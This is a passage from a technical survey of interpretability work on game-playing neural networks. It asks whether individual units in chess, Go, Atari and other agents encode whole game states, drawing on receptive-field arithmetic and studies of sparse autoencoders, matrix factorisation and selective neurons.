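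Results from Go suggest that training often doesn't teach a network to use its full receptive field well. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ten-block networks trained on the same million human games. One had only residual blocks, whose 20 convolutions are enough for every unit's receptive field to cover the 19×19 board. In the other, three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. The convolutional network recognised ladders with 59% accuracy, and the mixed network with 80%. On groups of stones that form a large ring, the convolutional network's mean squared error was 2.58, compared with 1.07 for the mixed network. The stones that decide a ladder were inside the convolutional network's receptive fields, but it hadn't learned to use them reliably. A unit that encodes the whole game state also needs a full receptive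 field, but having one doesn't show that the unit uses all of it.

### A detector for one tic-tac-toe position

It is easy to build a whole-state unit by hand for tic-tac-toe. Give the network three input planes, one each for X, O and empty squares, and choose a position to store. For each of the nine squares, set the weight to 1 in the plane that matches the stored position and to 0 in the other two. The weighted sum is then the number of matching squares, *m*. Subtract 8.5 and apply the ReLU:

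$$
a=\max(0,\;m-8.5)
$$

The stored position gives 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. A position with one wrong square gives 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, and positions with more wrong squares give even less, so the ReLU turns all of these values into 0.

Subtracting 6.5 instead makes the unit fire whenever at least seven squares match. Of the 19,683 ways to fill the grid, one has no mismatches, 9 × 2 = 18 have one, since each wrong square has two possible wrong contents, and 36 × 4 = 144 have two. The unit therefore fires for 163 of them.

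| Amount subtracted | Squares that must match | Fillings that activate the unit | Share of all fillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 7.5 | 8 or more | 19 | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 7 or more | 163 | 0.8% |
| 5.5 | 6 or more | 835 | 4.2% |
| 4.5 | 5 or more | 2,851 | 14.5% |

Many of these fillings can't arise in play. If the stored position is the empty board, for example, 82 of the 163 are legal: the empty board, nine positions with a single X, and 72 with one X and one O. A template is a unit that fires for boards close to a stored one. All five units in the table have the same weights and differ only in their bias, so a whole-state unit is the strictest kind of template, with no natural boundary between it and looser ones.

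We can also loosen the detector by ignoring some squares. If we keep the weights for three X's in the top row, set the other six squares' weights to zero and subtract 2.5, the unit fires for 3⁶ = 729 fillings, which share the completed row and can differ everywhere else. We can tell this unit apart from a template by changing one square at a time. The row detector stops firing if any of its three squares changes, and changing the other six has no effect. The template with 6.5 subtracted weights all nine squares equally, so starting from the stored position, it keeps firing after any two squares change and stops when a third does.

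A single 3×3 filter centred on the middle square covers the whole tic-tac-toe board, so even the first convolution can contain a unit that encodes the whole game state. Finding such a unit in a late layer of a tic-tac-toe network would therefore not show what depth contributes.

### The same detector on a chessboard

Chess doesn't need much more computation, provided that a unit has access to all 64 squares. A dense unit connected directly to the 12 planes for the current pieces can recognise one exact arrangement. It needs a weight of +1 for each piece of that arrangement on its own square and −1 for every other piece on every square. If the arrangement has 20 pieces, the unit then subtracts 19.5 from the weighted sum. Only the exact arrangement gives a sum of 20, because each missing or extra piece lowers the sum by 1. This is a shallow computation, whereas recognising that White can force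 mate, across thousands of arrangements with little in common, is far harder.

Convolutional networks need depth for this because a 3×3 filter covers only nine squares at a time. They have to assemble the board from patches, with each layer checking that several smaller regions all match. A whole-state unit on d4 takes four layers:

1. In the first layer, 16 filters each match one 3×3 patch of the stored arrangement, centred on files a, c, e and g and ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7. Patches centred on the edge hang over it.
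2. In the second layer, nine units on files b, d and f and ranks 2, 4 and 6 each check their four diagonal neighbours in the first layer. The unit on b2 checks a1, a3, c1 and c3, for instance, and so confirms a 5×5 region, or as much of it as lies on the board.
3. In the third layer, four units on c3, c5, e3 and e5 do the same with the second layer and confirm 7×7 regions.
4. In the fourth layer, the unit on d4 checks those four and so confirms the whole board.

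Each check is a conjunction like the one in tic-tac-toe. If a matching input contributes 1, the unit adds its four inputs and subtracts 3.5, so the result is positive only when all four match. The construction uses 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 channels, and AlphaZero has 256 in every layer. The network therefore has enough channels for a whole-state unit by its fourth convolution, long before its late layers.

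This detector ignores how the game reached the arrangement. To fire for only one input, it must also match the seven earlier time steps and the move counters. The first-layer filters also receive those planes, but the counters are graded, so one threshold can only test for "at least move 20". Testing for exactly move 20 takes another unit that checks the upper limit.

### How many positions a layer could store

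A wider layer has more units that the network could dedicate to single positions, but still far fewer than there are positions. Tromp bases the estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* on a random sample of positions, each of which he and others proved either reachable or impossible. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, gives the estimate's statistical margin as under 1%. Tromp's count distinguishes positions by castling rights and the player to move but ignores earlier moves, so there are even more distinct network inputs.

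If each of the 16,384 units in one AlphaZero chess layer stood for a different position, the layer would cover about one in every 3 × 10⁴⁰ positions. Even in training, a million steps of 4,096 positions each draw about 4.1 billion positions, counting repeats, or 250,000 per unit. So a network can't play chess by dedicating units to positions, and most of its capacity has to go to features that carry over to new ones. A few whole-state units could still exist among thousands of others, perhaps for positions that come up in many games.

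A layer can also distinguish positions without dedicating a unit to any of them. For example, 149 units that are each either on or off have about 7 × 10⁴⁴ joint patterns, enough to give each legal chess position its own. In such a code, every unit would be on for a vast number of positions. So if a late layer distinguishes two nearly identical positions, this is not evidence that it contains a unit for either.

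Width also makes superposition less necessary, because a layer with as many units as features can represent each feature with its own unit. Units in a wide layer can still respond to mixtures of features, though.

### The limit set by shared weights

The figure of 16,384 overstates the number of positions a convolutional layer could store, because AlphaZero's units share only 256 filters. Within a channel, the unit on e4 detects the same pattern as the unit on d4, shifted one file to the right. If the d4 unit detects an arrangement with pieces along all four edges of the board, no shifted copy can fit, so the other 63 units in its channel never fire. Storing one such position takes up a whole channel, which puts the limit nearer 256 positions than 16,384. The construction above needs 16 first-layer filters for each position, so 256 channels would hold only 16 positions unless the positions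 shared patches.

In endgames with few pieces, however, a king-and-pawn position with no pieces near the edges can shift by a file and still fit on the board, and the neighbouring unit will then fire. The channel therefore fires for several arrangements, although each unit in it fires for only one. A researcher who records only the highest activation anywhere in the channel would see those several positions and miss how selective the individual units are. A network can avoid the shifted matches by detecting the edge of the board, where the inputs drop to zero.

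The best Go network of Maddison and colleagues had 2.3 million parameters for 630 million connections, so each parameter was shared by about 270 connections on average. Each point on the board had its own bias, which loosened the sharing slightly. These biases could in principle switch a channel off everywhere except at one point.

In a separate experiment, Maddison and colleagues tightened the weight sharing by forcing every filter to be symmetric under rotation and reflection. A channel that responds to a position must then also respond, somewhere on the board, to that position's rotations and mirror images. A six-layer network predicted 49.4% of moves correctly with this constraint and 49.6% without it. If channels tuned to a single orientation had been important, accuracy should have dropped more. These networks predicted moves rather than values, so the result is only indirect evidence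 about value networks.

Dense layers don't share weights. Each of the 512 units in the standard Atari dense layer has its own 3,136 weights and can depend on the entire screen, so whole-state units are much more likely to appear here than in the convolutional layers below.

### Atari agents with frozen random filters

If networks tend to dedicate spare units to single states, a wider dense layer should have more units in use. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) partly tests this. Norton took the standard Atari convolutional layers, gave their filters random weights and froze them. He then trained only two dense layers, usually of 64 neurons each, and the outputs on top, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns a policy and a value estimate together. Control agents had the same design, but all their layers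 were trained.

Norton sampled 1,000 frames of play and counted a neuron in the first dense layer as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01. The counts below are out of 64.

| Game | Active neurons, frozen filters | Active neurons, trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–11 | 58–64 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

The five Pong agents with one or two active neurons played badly. Pong scores run from −21 to +21, and these agents averaged between −0.9 and −11.5, so they all lost more points than they won. Agents with three or more active neurons reached +14 to +20. The five weak agents had trained in a version of the game that randomly repeats a quarter of their actions. The paper's summary gives 1–3 active neurons for Pong without these random repeats, but its detailed results list five such runs with 3 to 8.

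Norton also varied the width of the dense layers in Pong. One agent with 32 neurons per layer had 5 active, three agents with 64 had 3, 6 and 8, and two agents with 128 had 5 and 14. All six scored at least +19. If agents used a fixed share of the layer, those with 128 neurons should have about four times as many active as the one with 32, but one of them also had only 5. Most of the extra neurons evidently went unused, though six runs are too few to rule out a weaker effect of width.

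To check that the active neurons mattered, Norton switched groups of them off during play. With only the active neurons left on, Pong agents scored about as well as before. With the active neurons off, every agent lost 21–0. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing every active neuron leaves the layer with almost no output, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same input on every frame. The control agents lost by the same score when Norton removed all 64 of their active neurons, which amounts to deleting the layer. The test is more informative in Freeway, where several agents did just as well without their active neurons. Those agents had learned to do little besides press "up", which earns about 65% of the best possible score when done on every frame.

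The most detailed analysis concerns a Pong agent that scored +19.2 with three active neurons. Two of them mainly helped choose the action. The third carried almost no information about which action to take, but switching it off cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4, which Norton attributes to its role in estimating value. In linear fits, the three neurons individually explained 26%, 8% and 27% of the variance in the agent's value estimate. A small neural network given all three activations predicted the estimate almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.993). This was expected, because the agent computes its value estimate from this layer and almost nothing else in the layer was active. The low individual figures show that no single neuron simply represented the value.

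These three neurons can't be whole-state units. If they were, each would fire on only one screen, so the agent would have one response for each of those three screens and a fourth for all others. It could not follow a ball that way, let alone win by 19 points. To play well with three neurons, an agent needs them to fire on a large share of screens, with a strength that varies with the situation. A small number of active neurons is therefore evidence against whole-state coding.

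Norton's criterion would also be a poor way to search for whole-state units, because it classifies neurons by their average output, regardless of how many states produced it. A neuron that fired on only one of the 1,000 frames would average 0.005 and count as inactive if it fired with strength 5, but would average 0.02 and count as active if it fired with strength 20.

### What training does with spare units

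The control agents used nearly all of their neurons, so ordinary training fills the available width, but it doesn't seem to produce specialists. Norton measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a layer's activations vary along. For 64 neurons, it ranges from 1, when they all copy one signal, to 64, when they vary independently and equally strongly. A control agent in Breakout had 51 active neurons in the first dense layer, but the output of its second had a participation ratio of only 3.6. If the layer consisted of whole-state units for different screens, their activations would hardly overlap and the ratio would be far higher. However, the ratio is sensitive to test conditions, and was 8.9 for the same agent without random action repeats.

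In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) studied width in larger Atari agents that learn values with Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Making every layer four times as wide worsened play and left a large fraction of the dense layer's neurons dormant, meaning almost inactive. Averaging each channel over all screen locations before passing it to the dense layer improved play and left fewer neurons dormant. This averaging discards much of the information about where things are on the screen, which a unit for one exact screen would need. The agents' better play therefore probably did not depend on such units. Some dormant neurons might still be whole-state units, because those are also inactive nearly all the time.

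Some units in image networks respond mainly to one training example. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic et al., 2024) scored channels and neurons by how strongly they depend on a single training image. A significant fraction of units scored high in self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, largely by telling individual images apart. Units in ordinary classifiers were mainly sensitive to a class of images instead.

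Units with high memorisation scores appeared in all layers, including the first. Memorisation across a layer as a whole did rise with depth, from 0.09 in the first layer of a small encoder to 0.31 in the eighth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unusual images produced more high-scoring units than typical ones. A search for whole-state units in a game network should therefore include early layers whose receptive fields are large enough, with particular emphasis on unusual positions.

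The encoders and the classifiers differ because their training objectives differ. Training an encoder to distinguish every image favors units specific to single images, while a classifier is trained to give the same output for all images of a class. A value network is closer to the classifier, since it should give the same estimate for all positions with equal prospects.

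## What units respond to in board-game networks

No paper, thesis or forum post appears to document a late convolutional unit that fires for only one board position, even in a small network, for Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Hex, Go or chess. A proper report would give the network's depth and width, the layer, the number of distinct positions sampled, the firing threshold and the share of units that behaved this way.

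This is only weak evidence against whole-state units, because hardly anyone has looked for them. The review of earlier chess work in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) covers probes, attention heads and look-ahead. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used probes and behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero network for Hex. Pálsson's 2024 thesis on chess, Sudoku and the board game Breakthrough, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, used probes, simpler models fitted to imitate the network, and saliency maps, which mark the squares that matter most to an output. These methods mostly concern whole layers or the network's output, so a layer could contain ten whole-state units without affecting any of the results.

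*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a forum post about the Go program Leela Zero, conjectures that much of chess can perhaps be learned by "memorizing specific positions". The post's example is a pawn on d4 as opposed to e4, so "positions" probably means where single pieces stand. Its evidence is that piece-square tables work reasonably well. Such a table gives each piece a fixed value on each square, and the program adds up the values of the pieces on the board. Moving an irrelevant pawn changes only one term, so the evaluation is a sum of local features rather than an encoding of the whole state.

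### Lookup-table features in Leela Chess Zero

The closest published result to a whole-state unit comes from a sparse autoencoder in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), which studied convolutional versions of Leela Chess Zero. The autoencoder used 2,048 features to describe the 256 activations at each square. On average, about 73 features were active at once, and together they accounted for 81% of the variance in the activations.

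Poupart wanted features that relate to plans. The training data therefore consisted of 200,000 starting boards taken from games between chess engines, each with a good continuation and some bad ones. The autoencoder received the activations for the starting board together with those for a later board from one of the continuations. It had two groups of features, common features *c* and differentiating features *d*, and an extra penalty kept their roles apart:

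$$
\lVert c^{+}-c^{-}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1
$$

Here + and − mark the good and bad continuations, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of activations entry by entry. If a common feature has the value 2 on the good continuation and 0.5 on the bad one, it adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the penalty. A differentiating feature with the same values adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, and adds nothing if either value is zero.

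Some of the resulting features look high-level. One seems to detect rook threats. It activates on a board where Black's rook can give check and on another where White's rook can take a knight. Another seems to concern protection. It activates on the king and on a square where kings are traditionally safe. Poupart chose these examples by hand from the 16 samples that activated each feature most, so they don't show how often the features activate for other reasons.

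Other features responded to one particular line of play. Poupart writes that these "act as lookup tables" and lists them among the autoencoder's unwanted features. The illustrated example is active on almost every square of one board and on no square of another, arbitrarily chosen board. The problem was worse among the common features, whose activity was spread less evenly over the lines of play. Their average entropy (a measure of evenness) was 2.81, against 3.24 for the differentiating features.

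This apparent whole-state encoding may well come from the autoencoder rather than from Leela. The penalty requires common features to have the same value on both continuations of a starting board. A feature that responds only to one starting board satisfies this perfectly, even if nothing in Leela is so selective. Poupart attributes the result to the common features overfitting certain lines of play. Each feature is also a combination of up to 256 channels, any of which may fire on thousands of boards. A line of play contains several positions, so a feature specific to one line needn't be specific to one position. Nobody has tested the illustrated feature on near-miss states, which would show how narrow it is.

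The study would probably have missed a feature that encodes a whole game state, because Poupart counted features with an activation frequency below 0.1% as dead. A feature that is active on only one of the 20,000 test boards has a frequency of at most 0.005%. Of the common features, 153 fell below the cut-off, but none of the differentiating ones did. Most of the 153 may be unused, but any features that store single positions would be among them.

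Poupart also trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the layers of a ten-layer network at four stages of training. The number of active features tended to rise with depth and was lower in the stronger versions of the network. With dictionaries of equal size, this rise means that the average feature is active on a larger share of the data in late layers than in early ones. That share should fall with depth if late layers were becoming collections of single-position detectors. A few features could still be exceptions, and Poupart advises care in drawing conclusions from this comparison.

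### Single units in AlphaZero's chess network

The best look at individual units in a large value network is a small part of the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues. They took 1.4 million random positions from grandmaster games and measured how each unit's activation *z* varied with each piece placement. If *s* is 1 when a given piece stands on a given square and 0 otherwise, the covariance is

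$$
\operatorname{cov}(z,s)=\mathbb{E}[z\,s]-\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[s],
$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all positions. It is positive if the unit tends to be more active when the piece is there. McGrath and colleagues drew the results for each unit as a chessboard with semi-transparent pieces. The piece with the highest covariance is fully opaque, weaker ones are fainter, and negative values are left out.

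The examples in the paper are all units aligned with the square e4.

| Layer | Channel | Pieces that go with high activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3, with the six squares in front of them empty |
| 1 | 90 | Bishop or queen on e4 |
| 1 | 92 | Opposing rook or queen on e5 |
| 1 | 91 | Bishop or queen on d5, and rook or queen on e3 |
| 1 to 20 | 10 | Two opposing central pawns |
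| 1 to 20 | 8 | Opposing light-squared bishop in the centre at first, then an opposing pawn on e4, finally a knight on c3 |

The first-layer units clearly fit local features. Some already generalise a little, since "bishop or queen" means "a piece that can move diagonally". But several of their pictures also contain pieces far from e4. The picture for channel 6 includes rooks on a1 and a8, although the unit's receptive field is the 3×3 area from d3 to f5.

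McGrath and colleagues explain this by correlations in the data. The row on d3, e3 and f3 occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still in their corners. Suppose, using invented figures, that the unit fires with strength 1 on 2% of positions, and only when there is a piece on e3, which is the case in 20% of all positions. The covariance with that piece is 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.016. Suppose also that a rook stands on a1 in 50% of all positions but in 90% of those where the unit fires. The covariance with the rook is then 0.018 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.008, so the rook appears at half the opacity of the e3 piece, even though removing the rook from the board would not change the unit's activation.

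A first-layer unit that detects nine squares can look as if it detects an entire opening position, but we can tell from its receptive field that it doesn't. In a late layer, every unit's receptive field covers the whole board, so the picture alone can't distinguish the pieces a unit responds to from those that tend to be present at the same time. The same problem applies to the evolving unit in channel 8, whose patterns McGrath and colleagues describe as increasingly global.

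Covariances between a unit's activation and piece placements could reveal a unit that encodes a whole game state, but only if that state is in the sample. Suppose a unit fires with strength *r* on exactly one of *n* sampled positions. Its covariance with a placement that occurs in a share *p* of the sample is *r*(1 − *p*)/*n* if the piece is there in that one position, and −*rp*/*n* if it isn't. With the negative values left out, the picture would show exactly the stored position, with unusual placements dark and common ones faint. A unit for a rare motif with a single example in the sample would give the same picture, so the picture wouldn't prove that the unit encodes a whole state. The covariances would also be tiny, at most about 0.00001, because activations in this network can't exceed 15. Scaling every picture to its strongest piece hides this.

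High-level features are harder to detect with this method than single positions. For example, if two pieces are each present in half of all positions, independently of each other, a unit that fires when exactly one of them is present has zero covariance with both. A unit that detects smothered mates all over the board would also show only weak covariances with pieces, spread across many squares.

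Each layer has 16,384 units. The paper discusses 20 from the first layer and follows two of them through the network. Neither looks like a whole-state unit in the last layer. The channel 10 unit still responds to opposing central pawns, a local feature that occurs in a great many games. The channel 8 unit's activity correlates with a knight attacking e4, which suggests that it responds to a relation between two squares. Two units are far too few to estimate how common whole-state units are.

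### Splitting layers into a few parts

McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns in whole layers with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that describes data as sums of a small number of parts. They ran 10,000 random positions through the network and treated every square of every position as one row of 256 channel activations, 640,000 rows in all. The method then finds a fixed set of factors, each a pattern across the 256 channels, and for every row a set of weights:

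$$
\hat{\mathbf Z}\approx\boldsymbol\Omega\,\mathbf F,\qquad \boldsymbol\Omega,\mathbf F\ge 0 .
$$

**F** holds the factors and **Ω** holds the weights. Because no entry in either can be negative, factors can only add to each other. Plotting one factor's weights over the 64 squares shows where that factor is present on a given board. Using 36 factors for each of the 20 layers gave 720 in total.

Several early factors are easy to interpret. One in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally towards the upper right, up to three squares away. Later layers extend the range, as expected from 3×3 filters. A factor in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which helps to work out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen on d2. The factors for reachable squares are close to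 local features, but the other two are better described as high-level.

McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in late layers. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations in late layers may no longer line up with the squares of the board, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without the layers before them. An unexplained factor is not evidence that units encode whole game states. Even the interpretations they offer for other factors are provisional. They checked 50 random positions for each of these factors and found that their interpretations held in most of them, but they say that only a quantitative test could settle whether the interpretations are correct.

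This method could hardly have found a whole-state unit. A unit that fires at one square of one position affects only one of the 640,000 rows. Even at the maximum activation of 15, leaving it out adds 15² = 225 to the squared error. Leaving out a pattern that appears in 1% of the rows with an activation of only 1 adds 6,400, so a fit limited to 36 factors will favour the common pattern.

Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, applied the same method to a smaller game. They trained AlphaZero agents on four-in-a-row, where players try to line up four pieces on a grid of 36 squares. They took activations from 14,907 random game states, with 256 channels at each square. Factors from different residual blocks captured diagonal, vertical and horizontal patterns. The paper calls these layers "intermediate" but doesn't state how many blocks the network had, so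 we can't say how late they are.

Lines along a given direction are local features if they cover a few squares, and closer to high-level features if they mark possible wins. Lin and colleagues also trained probes, which could detect three in a row from the intermediate layers and the value head, but not two in a row. Both results concern properties shared by many states. With 14,907 × 36 = 536,652 rows, the factorisation could not pick out single states any better than the one for chess.

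The best eight agents were stronger than the best human player by an average of 90 Elo points. But on 92 puzzles with a forced win within five moves, AlphaZero failed to find the win 45% of the time, and in some cases it blocked the opponent instead of building its own threats. This suggests that its network lacked a dependable feature for forced wins. Adding hand-made features to AlphaZero's outputs, including one for two in a row, improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 13%.

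### Go networks

Pang and Ito (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, borrowed their methods from image recognition. They visualised intermediate layers to see what happens during training, and covered parts of the board to test which ones mattered. If covering one corner lowers a move's predicted probability from 60% to 10%, for example, the prediction depends on that corner. The journal version of the paper (Pang and Ito, 2021) added Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by how strongly it pushes the network towards a chosen move and draws the weighted sum as a heat map over the board.

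Each of these maps explains one prediction on one board. A late unit could contribute to a map because it detects a common local shape or because it fires only for that exact board, and the map would look the same either way. Identifying a whole-state unit, the second kind, would require recording the same unit over many boards. Covering parts of the board would be more useful if researchers measured a single unit's activation instead of the predicted move, because a whole-state unit should stop firing whichever stones are hidden. Pang and Ito's networks also choose moves and do not estimate values.

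*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines a network that does both. Leela Zero's largest version has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels. The post's researchers found channels that keep an interpretable meaning through the network, much like the pawn detector in AlphaZero. From the weights of the two heads, they also worked out where the network keeps certain information. Information related to the board's value lies in checkerboard patterns across the board, and information about passing lies along the top edge. (They traced the network's judgement of ladders largely to one channel near its beginning.)

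A channel that carries the value estimate must be informative on practically every position, so it represents a global feature. Units at the top edge carry information about whether to pass, which has nothing to do with the stones there, so interpreting units by their place on the board can be misleading. The study is of little use as a search for whole-state units because it started from the output heads and one known tactic, and a unit that fires in a single position would be relevant to neither.

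A smaller Go network provides a clearer example of a high-level feature. In *GoNN*, the developer lightvector trained policy networks with 5 to 12 residual blocks and 192 channels on human games. Some included global pooling, which summarises a channel over the entire board and passes the result to the rest of the network. In a comment on the Leela Zero post, lightvector describes visualising the convolutional layer just before this step. A Go player could easily recognise one pattern there as predicted territory, the areas each side is likely to own at the end of the game. This network was trained only to predict the next human move and was never given a result or a score.

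Territory matters in almost every Go position, and boards with few stones in common can have the same balance of territory. A unit that helps represent that balance fires often and with varying strength. The evidence is a handful of pictures without activation frequencies, so it shows that such a feature exists but provides little information about the other channels.

The same comment mentions positions where Leela Zero fails to detect whether a large group of stones is in atari. In lightvector's view, networks like this learn layers of heuristics that nearly always work, and training doesn't correct the failures because they occur in such rare positions. If that is right, some late units may implement rules that are useful only in a small family of positions, and such a unit could easily fire just once in a modest sample. Units in Go networks that appear to encode whole game states therefore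 seem more likely to implement narrow heuristics than to store positions.

### Whether single units are worth examining

In Sokoban, a puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a network whose hidden state has 32 channels at each square, and reports that the interpretable features found by sparse autoencoders were already present in those channels. Individual channels predicted the agent's actions better than the autoencoder's features did, by an average of 5.9% in F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses. The network is a counterexample to two assumptions behind much of the work on sparse autoencoders, that single units mix several features and that learned features are easier to interpret.

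Some game networks dedicate channels to recognisable features, so recording channels one by one is worthwhile. But a unit's F1 score for a concept is high only if the unit fires in most of the states where the concept holds. If a concept holds in 1,000 sampled states and a whole-state unit fires in one of them, the unit's F1 is about 0.002. A ranking by F1 would put it at the bottom, next to units unrelated to the concept.

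Human judges would also have trouble recognizing a unit that encodes a whole game state. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three chess players looked at the board squares that most activated each learned feature or ordinary neuron, then rated its activations from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. If a unit encoded a whole game state, only one of its top boards would show that state, so the players would have good reason to rate the unit inconsistent.

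## What units respond to in video-game networks

Units in video-game networks are often easier to interpret than units in chess networks, because the objects on a screen have recognisable shapes and reappear in different places. In the standard Atari network, no convolutional unit receives input from the whole screen, so only neurons in dense layers, or in recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next, could encode a whole game state. Researchers have found selective units in convolutional and recurrent layers, and the best-documented ones all respond to something that many different screens share.

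### A submarine detector in Seaquest

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemy submarines and sharks, and rescues divers. Such and colleagues made videos that show a network's activations alongside the agent's gameplay. In an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of DQN, they used the videos to find a channel in the third convolutional layer that seemed to detect submarines.

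They checked this with a second tool. For each frame, it finds the channel's highest activation anywhere on the screen, then sorts the frames by that value and crops each one to the receptive field of the unit responsible. The crops with the highest activations showed submarines. The channel applies one filter at 49 positions, so it can detect a submarine almost anywhere on the screen.

This feature is in the third and last convolutional layer, but it is still local. Each of the 49 units receives input from only one patch of 36×36 pixels. If a submarine crosses that patch, the unit fires regardless of the score, the oxygen level or the divers elsewhere on the screen. In a network with so few convolutional layers, a unit's depth is a poor guide to how much of the screen it depends on.

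Like the top images for AlexNet's butterfly unit, the crops don't show how often the channel misses a submarine or fires for something else. Such and colleagues also looked for a submarine channel in agents trained by evolutionary methods, which adjust the weights by trial and error instead of by gradients. They found none, and the activations seemed more distributed. But those agents had learned a poorer strategy for Seaquest, so the difference may be due as much to the screens they encountered as to the training method.

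Crops don't help with a dense neuron because its receptive field is the whole screen. Such and colleagues instead generated images that maximise a neuron's activation. They show these images for three dense neurons from a DQN agent and three from a Rainbow agent in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. One of the Rainbow neurons seemed to capture the lanes of the road, which are present throughout the game. The ideal image for a whole-state unit would show one particular arrangement of cars, but these synthetic images are usually too blurred to show that much detail.

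### Neurons for flag possession

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play it from pixels in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. The main agent, FTW, passes each frame through a convolutional network and then through two recurrent layers. One layer updates at every step, and the other updates more slowly. The recurrent state can therefore hold facts that the current frame doesn't show.

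To find selective neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games of 4,500 steps each against scripted bots. For each fact about the game, they fitted a decision tree with a single split, which picks the neuron and threshold that best predict the fact. They called the neuron "distinctly selective" if the prediction was right on more than 97% of the 450,000 steps. FTW had four such neurons, while a baseline agent trained by playing against itself had two. One FTW neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding a flag.

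That neuron represents a high-level feature. Holding the flag matters for winning, and it can happen anywhere on the map, at any stage of a game and with the players in any arrangement. Because the maps are randomly generated, a neuron that stored one complete game state would almost never fire again in another game.

The 97% standard is less strict than it sounds, especially for rare facts. A rule can be wrong on at most 13,500 steps and still pass. If the teammate holds a flag on 10% of steps, or 45,000, the rule has to identify at least 31,500 of them. But if the teammate holds a flag on only 2% of steps, a rule that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time and passes. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted how strongly each selective neuron fires in each situation, which is a better check because it doesn't depend on how common the situation is.

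One neuron tracks whether an opponent is holding a flag, and the pixels that affect it most can change within a few steps. In one example, the neuron was first most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, then two steps later to both opponents. Two steps after that, once the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, it was most sensitive to the status display on the screen. A neuron that detected only one particular image would not rely on such different evidence.

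After 45,000 training games, information about the teammate's flag was spread over many neurons, and a single neuron represented it only from around 200,000 games onwards. This fits the idea that the most important and frequent features get their own units, since flags change hands in practically every game, while any single complete state is rare and matters little.

### Objects behind CoinRun's value estimate

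CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, where the player must avoid saws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability that it will complete the level. Researchers studying a convolutional CoinRun agent traced this estimate to features in a hidden layer.

They used a method called integrated gradients. Let *F* be the function that turns the layer's activations **a** into the value estimate. The method raises all activations together from zero to their actual levels, and adds up how much each one contributes along the way:

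$$
\text{attribution}_i=a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha\,\mathbf a)\,d\alpha .
$$

For example, if *F* = *a*₁*a*₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, the slope for *a*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for *a*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the full value of *F*.

The researchers then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to these attributions rather than to the activations. This favours features that affect the value estimate over features that are merely active. The resulting factors were close to single channels and corresponded to things such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it.

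The researchers edited the network's weights to remove the saw feature. The share of levels that the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead left the weights alone and made the saws invisible, the share rose to 32.2%. The network therefore relies heavily on the feature but evidently has other ways of detecting saws.

In CoinRun, the network's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame with no coin in view. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network mistook it for a coin. Someone who saw only the recorded values might have suspected that the network had recognised that exact screen.

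All of these features come from the third of five convolutional layers, where each unit's receptive field is 24×24 pixels on a 64×64 screen. This covers 14% of the screen, too little for a unit to encode the whole game state. The receptive fields become wider than the screen only in the fifth layer, where they are 78 pixels wide. Features in the later layers were much harder to interpret and seemed to respond to mixtures of objects. The CoinRun results are therefore least informative about the layers that could contain a whole-state unit.

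### Maps of DQN's last hidden layer

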